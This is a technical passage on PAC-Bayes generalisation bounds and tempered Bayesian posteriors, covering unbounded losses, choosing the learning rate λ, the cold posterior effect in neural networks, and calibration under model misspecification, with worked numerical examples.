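The basic bound is most convenient when the loss lies between 0 and 1. With the n, δ and KL divergence from the example, it then limits the generalisation gap to 0.107. For log-loss with probabilities of at least 0.01, σ² is about 5.3 and the limit rises to 0.494 nats.

Without such a condition, there may be no useful limit on the population loss. Suppose it rains on 1% of days and a model gives rain a probability of zero. Its population log-loss is infinite, yet at β = n its M is only 0.010. Zhang's inequality still holds for this model, but we can't tell from a low limit on M how badly the model does when it rains.

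One weaker condition allows for heavier tails. A loss meets it if there are constants σ² and c such that, for every model and every t between 0 and 1/c,

ln E[exp(t(L(θ) − ℓ(θ, z)))] ≤ t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)).

Banerjee and Montúfar show that the last term of the basic bound then becomes βσ²/(2(n − cβ)), for β below n/c. With σ² = 1/4 and c = 1, the term at β = 429 rises from 0.054 to 0.094.

For losses that are never negative, a limit on the average squared loss is enough. If E[ℓ(θ, z)²] ≤ m for every model, then

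E[exp(−tℓ)] ≤ 1 − tL + t²m/2,

because exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for positive x. With t = β/n, this gives L(θ) ≤ M(θ) + βm/(2n), so m simply replaces σ² in the basic bound. If m = 1, the limit on the gap in the example is 0.214. High losses cause no trouble here as long as they are rare enough to keep the average square below m.

Choosing β is harder for such losses because the best value may have no formula. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues therefore divide up the possible events instead of the values of β. For example, one can group the possible results by KL divergence, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on, then fix the best β for each range in advance and split δ among the ranges. If the k-th range gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²k²), the probabilities add up to δ, and the basic bound in the ten-weight example comes to 0.201. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use this technique to prove a bound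 that needs only a limit on the average squared loss and has no β to choose.

*Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) builds all its results on Zhang's inequality, but applies it to each model's excess loss, which is its loss minus that of a fixed comparison model. Excess losses can vary much less than the losses themselves, since two models may have high losses on the same data points. However, the comparison model is usually the best one, which is unknown, so these results show how fast a method learns but do not give the analyst a number to report.

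All these conditions concern the unknown source. A classifier's error rate lies between 0 and 1 by definition, but no finite dataset can prove that the average squared loss is below 1, because a rare, very large loss may not have occurred yet. The reliability of a bound for an unbounded loss therefore depends on how good the analyst's reasons are for believing the condition.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

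The bounds so far hold for a sample size fixed in advance. An analyst who recalculates the bound after each new data point, and stops when it looks good, has many chances to encounter a dataset on which it fails. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that bounds valid for all sample sizes simultaneously are especially useful for methods that learn from a stream of data. Several groups published such bounds in 2023.

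Most of these bounds rely on an extension of Markov's inequality by Jean Ville. To see how it works, fix λ = β/n instead of β and consider

W_n = E_p[exp(λn(L − L_D) − nλ²σ²/2)].

This quantity starts at 1, and whatever the data so far, its expected value after the next data point is no higher than its current value. A gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game behaves in the same way. Ville proved that such a process, if it is never negative, has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The change of measure then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all q at once,

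E_q[L] ≤ E_q[L_D] + (KL(q‖p) + ln(1/δ))/(λn) + λσ²/2.

This is the basic bound with β = λn, so for a fixed λ the analyst can check the limit as often as they like without weakening the guarantee. But the last term does not shrink as n grows. With λ = 0.429 and the same training error and KL divergence as in the example, the limit is 0.187 at 1,000 points and 0.139 at 10,000. An analyst who planned for 10,000 points could have chosen a smaller λ and reached 0.114.

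Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also show that a union bound extends any PAC-Bayes bound to all sample sizes. One choice is to give sample size n a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²), and these probabilities again add up to δ. At n = 1,000 this adds 14.3 nats to the KL divergence and raises the kl bound in the example from 0.158 to 0.181. The added nats grow only with the logarithm of n, and the bound divides them by n, so the increase in the bound becomes small for large datasets.

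## How strongly should the data count against the prior?

Ordinary Bayes gives every data point a weight of λ = 1, which means β = n. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any β fixed in advance, and they are usually lowest at a value other than n. Other methods of choosing λ give different values again.

### Ordinary Bayes and the bound

With log-loss and β = n, the constant Z of the Gibbs posterior is the average probability that models drawn from the prior give to the data. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood. The minimum of the objective is −(1/n) ln Z, so for the Bayesian posterior the basic PAC-Bayes bound becomes

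E_q[L] ≤ −(1/n) ln(Zδ) + σ²/2.

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) conclude in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that minimising the bound is the same as maximising the marginal likelihood. Among several model classes, the one with the highest marginal likelihood therefore has the lowest bound. Many Bayesians already choose a class this way.

This criterion penalises flexibility that the data don't justify. Suppose a coin lands heads in three of five tosses. One class contains only the fair coin, and another contains every probability of heads θ from 0.01 to 0.99, with a uniform prior. The fair coin gives the observed tosses a probability of 0.031. The best member of the larger class, θ = 0.6, gives them 0.035, but the marginal likelihood of that class is only 0.017 because most of its members fit badly. The bound is therefore lower for the class containing only the fair coin.

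Germain and colleagues also find that averaging over classes gives a tighter bound than picking one. Picking the better of two classes requires a failure probability of δ/2 for each, which in effect halves the larger Z, while averaging uses half the sum of the two Zs. In the coin example, averaging reduces the term −(1/n) ln Z from 0.832 to 0.745 nats.

The cost of β = n is the last term of the bound, σ²/2, which never shrinks. For a loss between 0 and 1 it is 0.125. With a KL divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05, the bound adds the following amounts to the training loss:

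| Data points | Added at β = n | Best β | λ at the best β | Added at the best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.148 | 429 | 0.43 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | 0.127 | 1,356 | 0.14 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 13,563 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

Germain and colleagues notice the same problem, with a constant four times as large, and show that the bound converges if β = √n. But this only describes how fast β should grow with n. At n = 1,000, β is about 32, and the added terms rise to 0.731.

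A tighter bound reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For the classifier with a training error of 8%, Catoni's bound at β = n and 1,000 data points is 0.155, close to its best value of 0.151. But with unlimited data it only falls to 0.122, still above the training error.

The best β can also be larger than n. For the basic bound and a loss between 0 and 1, this happens when KL(q‖p) + ln(1/δ) exceeds n/8. The added terms then total more than 0.25, even at the best β. A network that has moved very far from its prior can therefore have its lowest bound at λ > 1, but the guarantee is then weak.

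### Log-loss has no upper limit

Applying the bound to ordinary Bayes requires a further assumption, because log-loss can be arbitrarily large. One option in Germain and colleagues is a prior that excludes every model whose log-loss can leave a fixed range. Clipping the predictions also keeps the loss within a fixed range, for example by mixing each prediction with a little of the uniform distribution so that no outcome gets a probability below 0.01. Then σ² is about 5.3 and the constant term at β = n is 2.65 nats, which is more than the 2.30 nats lost by guessing uniformly among ten classes.

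The other option is to allow heavier tails. For linear regression with squared error, Germain and colleagues use the sub-gamma condition, the weaker tail condition with constants σ² and c from the previous section, here averaged over the prior. At β = n, this condition requires c < 1, and the constant term becomes σ²/(2(1 − c)).

Suppose there are ten independent inputs with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/4 on each coefficient, the formulas of Germain and colleagues allow c = 0.5 and σ² = 8. The constant term is then 8, although the noise contributes only 1 to the squared error. With a prior variance of 1/2 or more, c reaches 1 and the formula gives no bound. Their result explains why Bayesian model selection and PAC-Bayes agree, but it is a poor source of numerical guarantees at β = n.

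### A weight that depends on the sample size

Chérief-Abdellatif (2025), in *PAC-Bayes Meets Variational Inference*, works out how λ should change with n when the loss lies between 0 and 1. He assumes that the models whose population loss is within r of the best hold a share of at least (r/c)ᵈ of the prior, where d plays the role of the number of parameters. Restricting the prior to those models costs at most r in loss and d ln(c/r) nats of KL divergence. The Gibbs posterior has an objective at least as low, and the best choice of r gives

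E_D E_q[L] ≤ L(θ*) + d ln(ecλn/d)/(λn) + λ/8,

where θ* is the best model and e is the base of natural logarithms. Apart from the logarithm, the excess loss is of order λ + 1/(λn). It is smallest when λ is proportional to 1/√n, so β should grow like √n.

This conflicts with coherent updating, which requires the same λ for every batch. In the example with a KL divergence of 20 nats, the best λ is 0.429 for 1,000 points and 0.303 for 2,000. An analyst who updates on the first 1,000 points at 0.429 and the next 1,000 at 0.303 gets a total β of 732, whereas using all the data at once gives 607. The earlier points also count 1.4 times as much as the later ones, only because they arrived first. To correct this, the analyst has to return to the original prior and give the old data less weight.

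An analyst with a stream of data therefore has to give up one of the two principles, unless the source meets a condition that allows the excess loss to fall like 1/n (a fast rate).

Let X be the loss of model θ minus the loss of θ* on the same data point. One such condition, often called a Bernstein condition, is that E[X²] ≤ C E[X] for every model, with C at least 1. Models that are nearly as good as the best must then make nearly the same errors. For λ = 1/(2C) and a loss between 0 and 1, the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x² gives

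−(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)] ≥ E[X]/2.

Applying the information exponential inequality to X then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all q at once,

E_q[L] − L(θ*) ≤ 2[E_q[L_D] − L_D(θ*) + (KL(q‖p) + ln(1/δ))/(λn)].

The term that did not shrink has gone, and λ no longer depends on n.

For example, suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, and the model class contains the best possible classifier. Another classifier that disagrees with it on a share s of inputs has an error rate 0.8s higher, while E[X²] = s. So C = 1.25 and λ = 0.4. If 45% of the labels are wrong, C = 10 and λ = 0.05. Analysts rarely know C, so this result supports using a constant λ but doesn't tell them its value. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* develops conditions of this kind for unbounded losses.

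### Zhang's convergence results for λ below 1

For log-loss, Tong Zhang proved in 2006 that any fixed λ below 1 is enough for convergence when the prior gives enough weight to models close to the source. He does not need the loss to be bounded, because he measures error differently. The KL divergence of the source from a model can be infinite, and a posterior may keep some weight on such models however much data arrive. Zhang therefore uses

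D_ρ(s‖p_θ) = [1 − E_s[(p_θ/s)^ρ]]/(ρ(1 − ρ)),

where s is the source, p_θ is the model's distribution and ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1/2 this is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure in statistics. It is always finite. For the model in the previous section that rules out rain although it falls on 1% of days, D_½ is only 0.020.

The proof applies the information exponential inequality to the log-loss of θ minus that of the source. Taking ρ = λ gives

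E_D E_q[D_λ(s‖p_θ)] ≤ min over q′ of {E_q′[KL(s‖p_θ)] + KL(q′‖p)/(λn)}/(1 − λ),

where q is the Gibbs posterior. Suppose the models within 0.01 nats of the source hold a share e⁻²⁰ of the prior. With n = 10,000 and λ = 1/2, the right-hand side is at most 2 × (0.01 + 20/5,000) = 0.028.

The factor 1/(1 − λ) is 2 at λ = 0.5 and 100 at λ = 0.99, and at λ = 1 the inequality gives no bound. Ordinary Bayes (λ = 1) often converges too, but this is harder to prove because Zhang's general theorem then contains an extra term, which reflects how far models can by chance fit the training data better than the source does. Controlling this term requires conditions on the model class as well as the prior.

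The result is less useful under misspecification. If every model is at least 0.1 nats from the source, the right-hand side can't fall below 0.1/(1 − λ), so the inequality doesn't show that the posterior concentrates on the best model.

### When ordinary Bayes fails

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that ordinary Bayes can fail under misspecification even in linear regression. Their model assumed the noise was the same size everywhere, but in their simulated data its size varied. As the sample grew, the posterior put its weight on models with more and more variables. They also showed that the standard theorems on convergence under misspecification do not cover this regression model.

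A mixture of wrong models can predict better than any one of them. Suppose a coin is fair and the candidate models put the probability of heads at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The best single model is 0.4, with an expected log-loss of 0.714. The other two each lose 0.916, but an equal mixture of those two predicts 0.5 and loses only 0.693. Bayes' rule scores a class of models by the predictions of its mixture, so a class of individually bad models can score well. With three candidates the posterior soon settles on 0.4, but in a regression with ever more variables to choose from, new combinations of bad models can keep appearing.

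Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is SafeBayes, which learns λ from the data. For each candidate λ, it goes through the data in order, forming a Gibbs posterior from the points so far and recording the average log-loss of that posterior's models on the next point. It then chooses the λ with the lowest total loss. In the coin example, SafeBayes would assign the pair of bad models a loss of 0.916 instead of 0.693, so it favours posteriors concentrated on models that are good individually. In their simulations, it tended to choose a small λ when the ordinary posterior was not concentrated, and they call the results "quite encouraging".

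### Other rules for choosing λ

Martin and Syring choose λ so that 95% regions contain the best θ in about 95% of datasets. Since only one dataset is available, they simulate many more by resampling it with replacement, compute a region for each, and count how many regions contain the original estimate. If too few do, λ is too high.

Another option is to choose the λ whose mixture prediction has the lowest log-loss on data held out from training. Cross-validation does much the same, leaving out one point at a time. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can be unstable: once the posterior has concentrated, all values of λ in a fixed range give almost the same predictions, even when the model is misspecified. In 1,000 datasets simulated from a normal distribution, cross-validation on small samples mostly chose either λ = 0, which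 ignores the data, or an infinite λ, which ignores the prior.

The choice of λ still matters in small samples. If a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, five tosses all land tails about 1% of the time. An infinite λ then gives heads a probability of zero, which any finite λ avoids. In a similar experiment, McLatchie and colleagues found that λ still affected predictions for some datasets of 100 observations.

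A newer rule uses posterior predictive checks, which compare the real data with data simulated from the fitted models. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, compute how often simulated data have a lower log-likelihood than the real data. They choose the smallest λ for which this happens at least 10% of the time. On all five splits of a dataset about the word "bank", the rule gave λ = 0.4, where the Brier score was 0.003 to 0.021 lower than at λ = 1. Another value of λ usually did slightly better still.

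*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines where this rule fails. In a Gaussian regression with known noise and a flat prior, the posterior mean is the same at every λ. The log-likelihood of simulated data under the model that produced them depends only on the simulated noise. The check therefore gives the same result for every λ and cannot be used to select one.

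The rules can give very different values of λ because they are designed for different purposes. Suppose an analyst has 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 2 but assumes a normal model with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior on the mean, the Gibbs posterior is centred on the sample mean with variance 1/(100λ).

| Rule | What the rule aims for | Choice of λ |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes, with λ at most 1 | Low average loss of individual models | 1 |
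| Coverage | Regions that contain the best mean 95% of the time | 0.25 |
| Validation log-loss, with plenty of validation data | Low loss of the mixture prediction | About 0.003 |
| Posterior predictive check | Simulated data that resemble the real data | None passes |

At λ = 1 the 95% region contains the true mean only 67% of the time, because it is half as wide as it should be. SafeBayes doesn't correct this, since narrowing the posterior around the sample mean always reduces the average loss. Choosing λ by validation gives a posterior variance of about 3, which makes up for the noise missing from the model. This improves the predictions, but the posterior no longer describes what the analyst knows about the mean. Fixing the noise model would be better than any choice of λ. Coverage is the natural aim for anyone reporting uncertainty about θ, though with several parameters one λ may not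 give correct regions for all of them.

### The cold posterior effect

Most of the theory so far favours λ at or below 1, but in experiments with neural networks, values above 1 often work better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used careful sampling to approximate the Bayesian posterior of several networks. Its predictions were systematically worse than those of simpler methods, including standard training. Increasing the weight on the data improved the predictions significantly, for example with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-category counterpart of CIFAR-100.

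This is called the cold posterior effect, because a larger λ corresponds to a lower temperature T = 1/λ. Wenzel and colleagues raise both the prior and the probability of the data to the power 1/T, whereas information risk minimisation reweights only the data. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, their version equals a Gibbs posterior with λ = 1/T and a prior variance multiplied by T. At T = 0.1, the data count ten times and the prior variance is a tenth as large. Yijie Zhang notes in the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) that many studies also find the effect when they reweight only the data.

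The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports it for Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to estimate the value of actions. On MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games, scores were higher at lower temperatures.

If the prior and the likelihood are right and the computation is exact, λ = 1 should predict best on average. Researchers have therefore tried to find out which of these assumptions fails.

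**Data augmentation.** Image networks usually train on randomly shifted or flipped copies of each picture, so the training loss no longer corresponds to an ordinary likelihood. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used a much more exact sampling method and found that augmentation caused most of the effect in their experiments. But in 2022, Seth Nabarro and colleagues found the effect even after building augmentation into a proper likelihood.

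**Curated labels.** Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that benchmark labels are cleaner than the model assumes. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if three people independently give it the same label. If each would choose that label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³, which is the same as setting λ = 3. On this account, a cold posterior corrects for a likelihood that leaves out how people built the dataset.

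Independent Gaussian priors on the weights may favour implausible networks, and a larger λ reduces their influence. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that priors with heavier tails could improve predictions and weaken the cold posterior effect.

**Approximate computation.** Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, obtain the effect with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no augmentation, using mean-field variational inference, which treats all the weights as independent. In a linear regression with two inputs that are always equal, the data determine the sum of the two coefficients but not their difference. If the prior contributes a precision (one over the variance) of 1 for each coefficient and the data contribute 100, the exact posterior variance of the prediction at a new point where both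 inputs are 1 is 2/201, or about 0.010. The mean-field approximation gives 2/101, or about 0.020. Halving the temperature halves the approximate variance and almost exactly corrects the error.

The correction works only for data like the training data. At a point where the inputs are 1 and −1, the exact variance is 2 and the approximation again gives 0.020, so cooling makes the prediction even more overconfident. This fits the finding by Odgers and colleagues that temperatures above 1 do better on data unlike the training set.

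**Underfitting.** Yijie Zhang looks for what these explanations have in common. Raising λ always lowers the average training loss. If it also lowers the population loss of the mixture prediction, the ordinary posterior was underfitting, because another posterior does better on both. Misspecification therefore produces a cold posterior effect only when it causes underfitting. Zhang also finds that augmentation strengthens the effect by making underfitting worse. The link between the effect and underfitting follows almost directly from Zhang's definition of underfitting, so it helps diagnose the problem but doesn't explain its cause.

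He also shows that a reweighted posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. With two classes and λ = 2, a model that gives a label probability 0.8 is treated in training like one that gives it 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. The constants that rescale the probabilities at the training inputs become part of the prior. A larger λ amounts to assuming less label noise, which fits the explanation based on curated data.

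The most recent evidence gives more weight to approximate computation as an explanation. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximation methods and four families of priors on three image benchmarks, without data augmentation. The cold posterior effect varied greatly between approximation methods but little between prior families. It was strong for mean-field methods, mixed for the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around a trained network, and weaker for methods that train several networks and push them apart.

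These results don't rule out the prior as a cause. Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed and tested only simple families, and the earlier gains from heavy-tailed priors came from sampling methods they did not use. They also tried only temperatures of 1 and below, so they could not have found a case where λ < 1 was better. Approximation can't be the whole explanation either, because, as Yijie Zhang points out, other researchers made the effect disappear by changing the likelihood while keeping the same approximation method. As of late 2026, the most plausible view is that the effect has several causes, whose importance depends on the dataset and method.

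For practical work, Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation method first and then tuning the temperature on validation data, before spending effort on simple priors. The instability McLatchie and colleagues found is a weaker objection to this tuning, because neural networks do not meet the assumptions of their theorem. A PAC-Bayes bound would also need a union bound to account for the search over λ, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence for ten candidate values.

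## Why can its predictions be better calibrated?

Suppose a coin lands heads five times out of five. Standard training picks θ = 1 and predicts heads with certainty, so a single later tail gives it an infinite log-loss. With a uniform prior, the density of the Gibbs posterior is proportional to θ raised to the power 5λ, and the mixture prediction for heads is

(1 + 5λ)/(2 + 5λ).

This is 0.78 at λ = 0.5, 0.86 at λ = 1 and 0.92 at λ = 2.

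If we toss 4,200 coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 700 will land heads on all of their first five tosses, and about 600 of those will land heads on the sixth toss too. The calibrated prediction after five heads is therefore 6/7, or 0.857, which is the prediction at λ = 1. Using λ = 0.5 gives an expected 544 heads from the 700 coins, which is underconfident. Using λ = 2 gives 642 and standard training gives 700, which are both overconfident.

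If the prior describes the population of sources and the models are correct, the mixture prediction at λ = 1 is the probability of the next outcome given the data, so it is calibrated on average over that population. This explains the match at λ = 1. For other populations, the prediction at a different λ can be closest to the frequency. If every coin is fair, half of those that began with five heads land heads again, so all three predictions are overconfident and 0.78 is the closest. If half the coins are fair and the rest have two heads, the frequency is 0.985, and the prediction at λ = 2 is the closest of the three. Standard training's prediction is closer still, but its loss is infinite whenever a fair coin lands tails.

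### The part of log-loss that measures calibration

Analysts rarely know the population their data come from, but they can measure log-loss, and one part of log-loss is due to miscalibration. Suppose that an event happens with frequency c when the forecast is r. The expected log-loss on those occasions is H(c) + KL(c‖r), where H(c) is the entropy of the outcomes. Averaging over forecasts gives

expected log-loss = E[H(c)] + E[KL(c‖r)].

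The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known, which corresponds to the refinement part of the Brier score. The second part is the calibration term, which is zero only if every forecast matches its frequency. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general split this way.

The remaining uncertainty equals H(c̄) − E[KL(c‖c̄)], where c̄ is the overall frequency of the event. The subtracted term measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives this three-part split for proper scores and calls the subtracted term resolution, while *Calibration in Context* (2026) calls it discrimination.

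*Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) applies the split to whether a classifier's top-ranked class is correct. The table shows the same split for the 1,000 invented predictions in the first section, assuming all predictions in a bin have the same confidence.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Share of predictions | Gap | KL(accuracy‖confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
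| 0.60 | 0.65 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.028 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.021 |

The entropy at the overall accuracy of 0.79 is 0.514, the resolution is 0.039 and the calibration term is 0.020, so the log-loss is 0.514 − 0.039 + 0.020 = 0.495. The top and bottom bins have the same gap, so the expected calibration error treats them alike, but the bottom bin has four times the KL divergence because log-loss penalises errors near certainty more heavily.

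Pinsker's inequality, KL(c‖r) ≥ 2(c − r)², connects the two measures. It implies that the average gap is at most the square root of half the calibration term. In the example, this limit is 0.100 and the actual average gap is 0.065.

### From the PAC-Bayes bound to calibration

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average log-loss of models drawn from q, and therefore also the mixture's log-loss, because of Jensen's inequality:

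−ln E_q[p(z | θ)] ≤ E_q[−ln p(z | θ)].

The difference between the two sides is the Jensen gap. For the coin with five heads at λ = 1, and biases spread evenly as before, models drawn from q have an average log-loss of 0.493 on the next toss and the mixture has 0.410, so the expected gap is 0.083. After 50 heads in 50 tosses it falls to 0.011, because the models in q make more similar predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen call this the mixability gap and show that, under some conditions, its expected value shrinks like (ln n)/n if the data behave as the model and prior imply. A gap that stays large therefore suggests that the model is wrong.

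The calibration term is part of the mixture's log-loss, so the bound limits it too. Let H₀ be the irreducible entropy, which is the expected log-loss of someone who knew the true probabilities for every input. No forecast based on the inputs can leave less uncertainty than this, so

calibration term ≤ mixture's log-loss − H₀ ≤ E_q[L] − H₀ ≤ PAC-Bayes bound − H₀.

This inequality is the main theoretical link between information risk minimisation and calibration. Standard training can reach a low training loss through overconfidence, but the generalisation gap is then large. If a distribution has a low bound, its calibration term can be large only if H₀ is small.

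The limit is usually too weak to certify good calibration. In one example, 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, so H₀ = 0.325, and the average training log-loss is 0.35. The KL divergence is 20 nats, δ = 0.05, β takes its best value, and the models never give a class a probability below 0.01.

| Data points | Bound on log-loss | Limit on calibration term | Limit on average calibration gap |
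|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.519 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.506 | 0.181 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.366 | 0.041 | 0.14 |

With 1,000 data points, the limit is useless. In a two-class problem, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 0.5 anyway for a classifier that is right at least half the time at every level of confidence. Even with a million data points, the limit allows serious miscalibration.

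One reason is that the limit treats all excess log-loss as possible miscalibration, including loss from failing to tell easy cases from hard ones. The square root in Pinsker's inequality then enlarges small numbers. The analyst also rarely knows H₀. Without further knowledge, the only safe value is zero, which makes the limit on the calibration term equal to the whole bound.

Mixing can lower log-loss without improving calibration. In Foster and Hart's example, it rains every other day. One forecaster always knows the outcome and another says 50% every day, and both are calibrated. Their equal mixture gives a 75% chance of rain on rainy days and 25% on dry days, so it is badly underconfident, even though its log-loss of 0.288 is lower than the forecasters' average of 0.347. Averaging forecasts helps when the individual models are overconfident, as large neural networks often are, but it can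 worsen calibration when the models are already calibrated.

### When every model is wrong

The mixture can hedge only while q is spread over several models, and ordinary Bayes tends to remove that spread even when it is useful. Suppose a coin is fair but the only two candidate models give heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Each model has an expected log-loss of 1.204, while their equal mixture predicts 0.5 and has an expected log-loss of 0.693, the lowest possible.

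With equal prior weights, the Bayesian odds of the model that gives heads probability 0.9 against the model that gives it 0.1 are 9 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 101 tosses, the two counts differ by at least three in 84% of samples, and the odds are then at least 729 to 1 in favour of one model. The posterior puts almost all its weight on that model, though later tosses may shift the weight to the other. Its prediction is close to 0.9 or 0.1 for an event that happens half the time, and its log-loss is close to 1.204. This failure becomes more likely with more data.

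*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2020) explains the general cause. The average loss E_q[L] is always lowest when all the weight is on the best single model, and as β grows with n, the KL penalty becomes too weak to keep q spread out. This does no harm if the best single model predicts at least as well as every mixture, as it always does when one of the models is correct. Otherwise, some mixture predicts better than the best single model, and minimising the average loss is the wrong way to find it.

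Changing the inverse temperature β does not generally solve the problem. Zecchin, in *Robust Bayesian Learning*, points out that generalised Bayesian learning counts only the average training loss at every β and ignores how well the models predict together. Suppose exactly half the tosses land heads and the example includes a third model, which gives heads a probability of 0.3 and has a log-loss of 0.780. With equal prior weights, the Gibbs posterior gives the 0.1 and 0.9 models equal weight and favours the 0.3 model more strongly as β rises. The prediction falls from 0.433 at β = 0 towards 0.3, so no β gives the correct prediction of 0.5.

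### Rewarding disagreement between models

Masegosa's remedy is a more accurate version of Jensen's inequality, which subtracts a term for the variety of the models' predictions:

mixture's log-loss ≤ E_q[L] − V(q), where V(q) = E_z[Var_q(p(z | θ)) / (2 max_θ p(z | θ)²)].

V(q) is zero if all the models make the same predictions. For the fair coin and an equal mixture of 0.1 and 0.9, the variance is 0.16 and the maximum probability is 0.9, so V(q) = 0.16/1.62 = 0.099. The upper limit falls from 1.204 to 1.105, which is still far above the true 0.693 but is now lower for the equal mixture than for either model alone.

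The corresponding second-order PAC-Bayes bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all q at once:

mixture's log-loss ≤ E_q[L_D] − V_D(q) + (KL(q‖p) + ½ ln(1/δ) + ½ψ)/β.

Here V_D is the average of the same variance term over the training data. Because ψ depends on the unknown source but not on q, the analyst can minimise the bound without being able to compute its value. Masegosa also derives a version with a more accurate variance term, which lowers the limit for the fair coin to 0.992.

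The bound gives a reason for diversity in an ensemble, a set of separately parameterised models. Under the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, an ensemble of identical models can be optimal. In Masegosa's experiments, the members of each ensemble started from the same parameters and trained on the same batches, so only the variance term could make them differ. These ensembles had lower test log-loss than single models on two datasets of small images, both in classifying images and in predicting the bottom half of an image from the top half. The gains were smaller when q was a bell curve with independent weights, and none of the bell-curve methods beat a single model at classifying CIFAR-10 images.

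A simulated regression in the appendix of an earlier version, *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019), shows where the improvement comes from. The true noise has a variance of 5, but the model assumes 1. The ordinary posterior concentrates on the best line, so it predicts far too little noise. The second-order method spreads out the line's intercept, and a spread with a variance of 4 would bring the total predictive variance to 5.

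This remedy does the opposite of SafeBayes, which favours posteriors concentrated on individually good models. Masegosa considers this concentration the main reason Bayesian predictions are poor under misspecification. The two methods serve different purposes. An analyst may spread the intercept to imitate noise when the goal is accurate probabilities for new observations, but not when it is the best single regression line.

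### Scoring the mixture itself

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PACᵐ-Bayes*, replace the average log-loss with the log-loss of a small mixture. Their objective is

−(1/n) Σᵢ E[ln((1/m) Σⱼ p(zᵢ | θⱼ))] + KL(q‖p)/β,

where θ₁, …, θₘ are independent draws from q. At m = 1 this is information risk minimisation with log-loss. As m grows, the first term falls towards the training log-loss of the full mixture. In code, the change can be as small as one line, which takes the logarithm of an average instead of the average of logarithms.

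The next table applies the objectives to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, again with only the models 0.1 and 0.9, and with enough data to make the KL penalty negligible.

| What the objective scores | Prediction for heads | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-loss | 0.90 | 0.984 |
| Average log-loss minus Masegosa's first variance term | 0.90 | 0.984 |
| Average log-loss minus the more accurate variance term | 0.79 | 0.767 |
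| PACᵐ with m = 2 | 0.67 | 0.684 |
| PACᵐ with m = 10 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| The full mixture | 0.60 | 0.673 |

The first variance term is too small to outweigh the difference in loss between the two models, so the method still settles on one of them. Even m = 2 removes most of the error.

Morningstar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mixture's population log-loss is at most the new objective plus a term that does not depend on q. This term compares training and population losses for models drawn from the prior. It can grow with m, so a larger m does not necessarily give a lower bound.

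In the paper's first experiment, the data come from two well-separated bell curves, but the model is a single, narrower one. With five data points, the ordinary Bayesian prediction has a KL divergence of 9.6 bits (6.7 nats) from the truth. The paper's objective, with m going to infinity, reduces this to 0.38 bits. With unlimited data, the Bayesian prediction has a divergence of 10.0 bits, slightly worse than with five points, because the small sample left some spread in the posterior.

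They then trained small neural networks on 10,000 points from each of three regression problems. The table gives the KL divergence of the predictions from the truth.

| What the model gets wrong | Ordinary variational inference | Masegosa's more accurate bound | PACᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the noise | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Outcomes that form two groups | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

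A more flexible q alone did not solve the third problem. When Morningstar and colleagues let q be a mixture of bell curves, the ordinary objective still gave 14.19, while PACᵐ gave 0.63. The large improvements come from models they made wrong on purpose. On image completion, performance improved with m at first, then levelled off or got worse.

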